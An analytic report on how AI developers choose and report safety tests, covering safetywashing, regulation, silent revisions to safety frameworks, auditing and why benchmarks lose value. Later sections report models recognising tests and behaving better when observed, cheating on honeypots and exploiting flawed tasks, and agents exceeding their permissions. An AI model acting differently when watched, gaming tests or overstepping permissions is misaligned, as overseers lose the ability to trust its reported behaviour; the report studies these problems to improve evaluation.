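About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The average correlation between the ability tests themselves was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. More capable models scored worse on the safety benchmarks for sycophancy and weapons-related knowledge, so a company could not improve those scores only by building a larger model.

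A company could mislead readers even with a real test such as BBQ, which has one half made up of ambiguous questions and another of clear ones. The clear questions mainly test reading comprehension and are included for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless used results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. If a system card contains only one BBQ score, readers need to know which questions it covers.

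A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues would reply that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so researchers should work on others and companies should not attribute the gains to safety work. This is a good argument about who deserves credit, but a customer choosing between two models may care only about which one is safer.

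The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 70%, even if the models were a random sample. Several models came from the same families, which increases the uncertainty.

The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, whereas a developer usually compares a few versions of similar ability. If those versions varied only a third as much in capability as the 26 models did, a correlation of 80% would fall to about 40%, assuming a linear relationship with constant scatter. A benchmark that mostly tracks size across the whole industry could therefore still help a company choose between two candidates for release. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

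The correlations show which tests a company could use for safetywashing, but not whether any company chose a test for that reason. If the motive were common, developers should be reporting many flattering safety scores, but the safety columns of the AI Index table were mostly empty. OpenAI's only result there was for resistance to jailbreaks, where more capable models seem to have little advantage. xAI also published an unfavourable result from its audit with Petri. These few cases don't rule out safetywashing, since the companies may have left out worse results, but they are evidence against it as a general explanation.

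A complete list of the safety tests a company ran before a release, with the scores, would show whether safetywashing explains which results it published for that release. If the company had published the flattering results and left out the others, that would be strong evidence of safetywashing. If it had left out good and bad scores alike, cost, confidentiality or poor fit would be better explanations.

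### Display or lack of expertise?

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders expect them. Following the procedures strictly might interfere with the work, so organisations keep the procedures separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a company might run a respected safety test for its system card while its managers use other information to decide whether to launch the model. This can happen without anyone lying, and the staff who run the test may take it very seriously.

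In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company can recognise, understand and use outside knowledge only if it already knows something about the subject, and that it gains much of that background knowledge by doing its own research. They called this ability absorptive capacity. On this view, a company may neglect a published test because nobody on its staff can judge whether the test is good or adapt it to the company's own product.

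Both theories can explain why a system card contains a test score with hardly any detail. To tell them apart, an observer would have to watch what happens inside the company when something changes. This would also help show whether the test just doesn't fit the product.

| Event | If the test is for display | If the company lacks expertise | If the test doesn't fit the product |
|---|---|---|---|
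| The model gets a bad score | The launch goes ahead and nothing changes | Staff can't tell how serious the score is | Staff can show from real use why the score is misleading |
| The company hires specialists | Reports improve but decisions don't | Published tests come into routine use | The company writes better tests of its own |
| Public attention moves elsewhere | The test disappears from the reports | Little changes | Little changes |

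The public evidence gives each theory some support. A company employee told Reuel and colleagues that bias was something to downplay in the current political climate, which is the kind of response to an audience that the theory of decoupling predicts. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 despite its MASK score could be another example of decoupling, or of poor fit if honesty under pressure really matters less in a programming model.

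Absorptive capacity could explain why xAI adopted MASK, since one of the test's authors advised the company on safety. It could also explain why Anthropic, whose researchers wrote early sycophancy tests, later measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. OpenAI is harder to explain. It did not simply lack expertise, since it was already researching related problems when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that knowledge also has to move between the parts of a company, and at OpenAI it may not have reached the people who ran the release. But if the theory can explain both adoption and non-adoption in this way, it is hard to test without knowing who spoke to whom.

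Different explanations can also apply to different tests at the same company. A developer might run a bias test mainly for display, lack the staff for a laboratory trial, and reject a published sycophancy test because its own is better. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could check which explanation fits each test by noting who saw the result before launch and what they changed because of it.

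## Do laws and public commitments require published methods?

The European Union, California and New York now regulate the most capable AI models, but all three let developers choose their tests. The EU comes closest to regulating methods, because developers there must meet a quality standard. The two states mainly require developers to publish how they assess risk. The table below compares these laws with three voluntary documents.

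| Instrument | Date | What it requires of the method | Role of outsiders | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools | None required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025, voluntary | Evaluations that are at least state of the art | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | None of its own |
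| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Disclosure of their part in the assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published framework, much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls | An external auditor | None |
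| US draft guidance on benchmarks | January 2026, voluntary | Recommended practices for automated tests | None required | None |

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

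The Act also mentions published methods directly in an annex on technical documentation, which requires developers to describe their evaluation strategies and results based on "available public evaluation protocols and tools" or on other methods. Developers may therefore use private tests, but they must still describe their criteria and metrics. They give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and do not have to publish it, so officials could learn exactly how a company ran a test even if the public sees only a score.

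The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. With access to a model, officials could run a published test themselves and compare their score with the company's. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest possible fine would be €300 million.

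### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

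The safety chapter requires signatories to gather information about each risk from sources other than the model itself, such as research literature and records of past incidents, which in effect means looking for other people's findings. Signatories must then run evaluations of their own model that are at least state of the art. The Code gives examples of suitable kinds, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, but it doesn't prescribe any particular published test.

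The Code is more specific about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring testers to try to match both the skills of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. For example, testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A company that asked each question once, without tools, could struggle to meet this standard if attackers would have tools and time.

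Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The rule covers who tests the model and what access they get, but not which tests they use, so an evaluator could meet it with private questions that the company never sees.

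During development, signatories can run lighter evaluations that need not meet the Code's detailed standards, at points they choose in advance. They must carry out the full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

### What "state of the art" could do

A standard of this kind could make a published test the expected one even though no law names it. For example, if a company used the single-answer form of the Virology Capabilities Test instead of the harder, multiple-response form that SecureBio recommends, an official could ask why it chose a form that may hide progress.

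The Code's introductory principles allow two good answers. The company can say that a less advanced method is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. A model's failure on even the easy form might support this answer, at least as part of a wider assessment. The company can also say that it has an alternative that achieves equal or better safety, which a side-by-side comparison with the published test could show. If the company had neither answer, the official would have good grounds to ask for the recommended form, and other companies would then have a reason to use it from the start.

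The safety chapter could also affect developers outside Europe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may help shape global expectations for the most advanced models.

However, the argument works only where experts broadly agree on which test is better. Published sycophancy tests measure several largely unrelated behaviours, so a company could defend almost any choice among them. A private test could also be the most advanced available, and a state-of-the-art standard would then favour it over any published test. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure but does not require them to.

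Under the same standard, a company could get credit for paperwork without improving its tests. It has to describe its evaluations to the AI Office, and calling a test rigorous is easier than making it rigorous. METR (2025) released a public-domain model safety framework with headings that include qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. Such a template can help a company understand its duties, but a company could also copy the wording and leave its tests unchanged.

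The public would find it hard to judge a company's testing from what it publishes. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with "high-level descriptions" of the results. The standard's effect on testing will therefore depend heavily on whether officials have the time and expertise to question what companies send them.

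### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

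The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to run a named test has a legal duty to run it. This makes the promise more reliable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise only "appropriate evaluations". The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, half the cost of the thorough test in the invented cost-benefit example, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to run an expensive test.

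New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. This requirement would have regulated test protocols much more closely than California does. The amended act follows California's approach and centres on a published framework.

Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with those who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. These organisations could require a published test for certification. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It concerns who may audit and how they behave, so it would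 leave the choice of test open.

### Voluntary federal measures

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine a company's test methods under such an arrangement, but the company could also ask the auditor to check only its procedures.

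The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, deals with methods more directly. In January 2026 it published draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations, covering how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. It invited comments until the end of March. Encarnación and colleagues, writing later in 2026, still describe the guidelines as a draft.

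CAISI's draft guidelines are voluntary, but SB 53 could give them some legal weight. If CAISI finalises them and they count as a national standard, large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they approach the guidelines. The guidelines would still apply only to automated benchmarks, not to laboratory trials.

### Silent changes to companies' promises

Companies also make public commitments in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. A framework can name a published test, as xAI's did with MASK, but the company can later rewrite the framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this rewriting a reader could discover from the company's own account of the changes.

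Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions made by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the company would disclose, and then looked for each material change in the company's changelog or announcement. On the strict measure, a change was silent unless the changelog or announcement showed which commitment had changed and in which direction. On the lenient measure, it was silent only if neither mentioned even the general type of commitment.

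Companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and had published no account of any of them. The results for commitments about testing and evidence follow.

| Subject of the commitment | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
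|---|---|---|---|
| What the company will evaluate | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| When it will evaluate, and which result counts as dangerous | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| Evaluation method | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Involvement of third parties | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Disclosure of methods and results | 42 | 69% | 29% |
| Consequence of a result | 57 | 53% | 28% |

Of the 58 changes to methods, companies clearly identified 16, mentioned 18 only in general terms and left out 24. Methods have the highest strict rate in the table, but their 95% interval (60% to 82%) overlaps with those of other subjects. Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between subjects.

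Some of the changes would matter to anyone trying to check a test. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous level of AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the doubling and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions this.

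xAI's removal of its MASK threshold in June 2026 is the clearest case involving a published test. In its place, xAI wrote that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, a term that also appears in the EU Code. The shared wording suggests that xAI was adapting its framework to the Code, although it doesn't prove that this is why xAI dropped the threshold. If it was, xAI moved closer to the language of European regulation and further from a published method at the same time.

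Microsoft's case is evidence that regulation can lead a company to lower its own standard. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval the EU Code requires for reviews. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about the first kind. The gap on the strict measure is also less certain than the standard test suggests,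 because many of the changes came from the same few revisions.

The study has two other weaknesses. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently of them. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, so it depends heavily on how a coder reads a vague announcement. Zhu's categories also do not measure whether a commitment was worth keeping. Removing the MASK threshold counts as a weakening, even though critics doubted that the test suited its purpose.

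Existing rules do little to expose such changes to safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code must keep a changelog explaining how and why they updated the framework. A general statement about improved processes could satisfy either rule. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Under this proposal, xAI would have had to state that it had removed a 50% limit on dishonesty.

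Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every edit for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for its largest revision. In one revision that Zhu examined, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's other notes left two of them unclear.

### What an auditor would need

A complete list of changes would show which test a company promises to run, but not whether it runs the test properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit that would give outsiders increasing confidence in a company's claims.

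At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They run their own tests but rely heavily on what the company tells them about its practices. At the second level, which takes months, they also repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. The first level costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain, according to the paper. The third and fourth levels, neither of which was feasible when the paper came out, involve continuous access and are designed to detect deliberate deception.

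To repeat a company's evaluation, auditors need the questions, the scoring instructions and the exact version of the model. A report that met the STREAM standard would describe much of the procedure, but auditors would also need the test logs, enough computing power and the ability to switch off safeguards. They would have to confirm that the company tested the same model it released. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

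A sample can miss a badly run test. Suppose that a company reports 40 evaluations and has misdescribed four of them. If auditors repeat eight chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the four is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

If auditors repeat 20 tests, the chance of including one that the company has misdescribed rises to about 95%. If the company has misdescribed only one test, a sample of eight will include it 20% of the time. Auditors would therefore do better to choose the tests that matter most to the release decision than to rely on a small random sample.

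Repeating a test also shows only that the company ran it as described. An auditor could exactly reproduce o3's score on the single-answer virology test without noticing that the format might hide progress. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should be free to choose their own measures and check whether a test measures what it claims to under realistic conditions. They also want companies to promise not to train on auditors' questions without consent.

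This freedom makes audits harder to compare, and according to the paper, no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. Strict criteria would make comparison easier, but companies could then prepare specifically to meet them. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and so have an interest in the growth of auditing. But anyone repeating a test needs logs and model access.

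### Enforcement so far

No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer for its choice of test. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in force. Any dispute over a method could also stay confidential, because companies send detailed documentation to the AI Office and publish only summaries.

The nearest public example is METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments, which was voluntary. OpenAI could have rejected METR's recommendations without breaking any law.

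## How long does a published test stay useful once developers adopt it?

A test can be state of the art when a company adopts it and lose much of its value within two years. OpenAI released the coding test SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, it urged other developers to stop reporting scores on the test. Tests of behaviours such as honesty have the further problem that newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

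There are four main ways for a test to lose value, and each leaves a different pattern in the scores.

| Problem | What an observer would see | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: the test no longer separates the best models | Leading scores bunch together near the highest score so far | A harder or larger version, or retirement |
| Contamination: test material is in the training data | Higher scores on old public questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Held-out questions, private sets |
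| Training towards the test | Scores improve on this test but not on others of the same kind | Tests written after training |
| Recognition: the model notices the test | Different behaviour in the test and in similar real use | More realistic tests, comparison with real use |

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. If the top models are tied at a low score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and it may still separate better models later.

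Their index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the uncertainty expected on a test of *n* questions:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 81% and the fifth scores 77%, *S* is about 0.90, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. But the usual formula for uncertainty divides by the number of questions, *n*, instead of √*n*, which would make *S* only 0.09. The researchers chose √*n* so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. When they tried *n*, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five.

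The main result therefore depends heavily on this choice. By the researchers' measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, although the trend with age was weak. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula and partly because a larger test can distinguish between models that are closer in performance.

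When models score too high on a test, the usual remedy is a harder one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best current models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark comes out, because a test on which they already score 80% leaves little room to measure improvement. But hard tasks are expensive to make, and even METR's task set for measuring time horizons has few very long tasks.

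### The life of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, which the model has to solve by changing the code. Short programs called unit tests, which the model can't see, then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. One required the exact wording of a warning message that was not in the task description. Such tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, so the test could miss a dangerous capability.

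According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. It then worked with SWE-bench's creators to release 500 of the remaining tasks as a new test. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had not just picked easier tasks.

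OpenAI used the new version as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of risk from models that act on their own. This is a well-documented case of a company adapting an outside method and tying it to a safety policy, though OpenAI did not specify a score that would block a release by itself. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training because the code was public.

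The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the test were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. Most of the flawed tasks had unit tests that required unstated details or checked for features missing from the task description.

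OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole test. It represents about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. If the other tasks were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the unit tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The audit is good evidence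 that contamination affected all three companies' models, but it doesn't measure how much contamination raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026, it audited that test too, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

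Models can pass some broken tasks, since otherwise none could have scored above 73%. Some tasks had unit tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, but these made up less than a tenth of the total, too few to explain a score of 80.3%. Models must also have passed some tasks with unfair or misleading requirements, by guessing well or remembering the answer, unless the reviewers were wrong to call those tasks broken.

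### What the coding case teaches about tests of behaviour

Some lessons from SWE-bench Verified also apply to honesty tests such as MASK, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Three software developers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified, and serious flaws still got through, so a company that adopts an honesty test should expect to find mistakes in the test's scoring too. Public scenarios can also end up in training data, whatever their subject.

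Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a test for dangerous skills looks more dangerous, and its developer may take unnecessary precautions. Memorising the right answers to an honesty test makes a model look safer.

When models saturate a coding test, researchers usually need to write harder tasks, but a perfect score on a safety test may be exactly what the company wants. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test can't show further improvement, but it could still show if a later model got worse.

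A model can score zero on a test for a behaviour and still show that behaviour in use. If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, for example, the rate could be 1%, which would mean many failures for a product with millions of users. The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

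### Training towards the test

A developer can train a model to do well on a test without copying its questions. In the invented study of shop assistants, the company might write thousands of training examples that resemble the 200 published scenarios. The assistant could then give misleading answers in 4 of those scenarios instead of 40, but still mislead customers in 35 of 200 new scenarios about insurance. The training would have made the assistant more honest, but mostly in conversations like those in the test.

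The best check is a test that did not exist during training. In the same update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how a test that tempts the model to misbehave was related to training. Readers need this information for any behaviour test, because a company that finds a problem will naturally train against it and then report the improvement on a similar test.

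An informal experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a familiar kind of test might be misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task that happened to have them. peralice concluded that the model had improved mainly on honeypots it could tell apart from ordinary work. The research took only a couple of days, used a single ordinary task for comparison, and can't show whether the model cheated less because it was trained towards honeypots or because it recognised them.

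Recognition of the test probably played some part. When peralice added a line to one honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers can count how often a model mentions, in its answer or its reasoning, that it may be in a test. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave early figures of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out the test or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These rates come from different models and probably from different tests, so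 they don't show a trend.

Newer system cards report more signs that models recognize tests. OpenAI's card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

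A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore has an investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test appears connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

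Earlier experiments suggested that recognising a test makes models look better behaved. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. A similar experiment on Opus 4.6 modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

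*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' output identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

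The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the result. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because a genuine warning looked like a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real work, because the test cases in that comparison matched the real cases only approximately.

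The test was still somewhat useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with higher scores also tended to do better in real use, though the ranking is uncertain because it covers only six models. A company could therefore use such a test to choose between two versions of a model, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning.

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work. This takes constant effort, because a simulation that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for new kinds of misbehaviour, then turns some of what they find into fixed tests. This supplies new tests, although each will probably become less useful in the same way.

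### Weaknesses present from the start

A new version of a test can have the same limits as the old one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well, such as biased answers or jailbreaks from a fixed list. New questions of the same kind would reduce contamination but would not reveal an unforeseen danger. Only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, and 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

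The review also shows why a refusal rate is a poor measure of risk. It suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real conversations. In the test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations, and requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The review's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test, and it leaves out severity, so the rarer answers could still do more harm.

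### Public or private tests?

Public tests let outsiders compare companies and check the tests for mistakes, but developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping a test private reduces that risk but prevents outsiders from checking it. After its first audit, OpenAI said it would invest in privately written benchmarks. By November 2026 it was promoting GPT-6.2 Astra with an internal test, GDPval v2, alongside tests from other companies. Readers can't tell whether GDPval v2 has as many broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro, where the figure is 30%.

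Keeping a test secret also protects it less than it seems to. A test that a company keeps to itself can't contaminate a rival's models, but the company's own staff can still train towards it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

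A compromise is to publish part of a test and have an independent organisation keep the rest hidden. Outsiders could inspect the public questions and scoring rules, and a large gap between a model's scores on the two parts would suggest contamination. The organisation would have to divide the questions at random, so that both parts were equally hard, and hide enough of them to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public questions and 72% on the hidden ones. With 500 hidden questions, the 8-point gap is about three standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. With only 100, it is about 1.7 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence of contamination.

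Hiding the questions solves only part of the problem for tests of behaviour, because a model can recognise a scenario as artificial even if it has never seen it before. The organisation would also have to compare test results with behaviour in real use, and most records of that behaviour are available only to developers. It would need money for new questions. Benchmark authors who never learn whether anyone uses their tests have little reason to keep adding questions.
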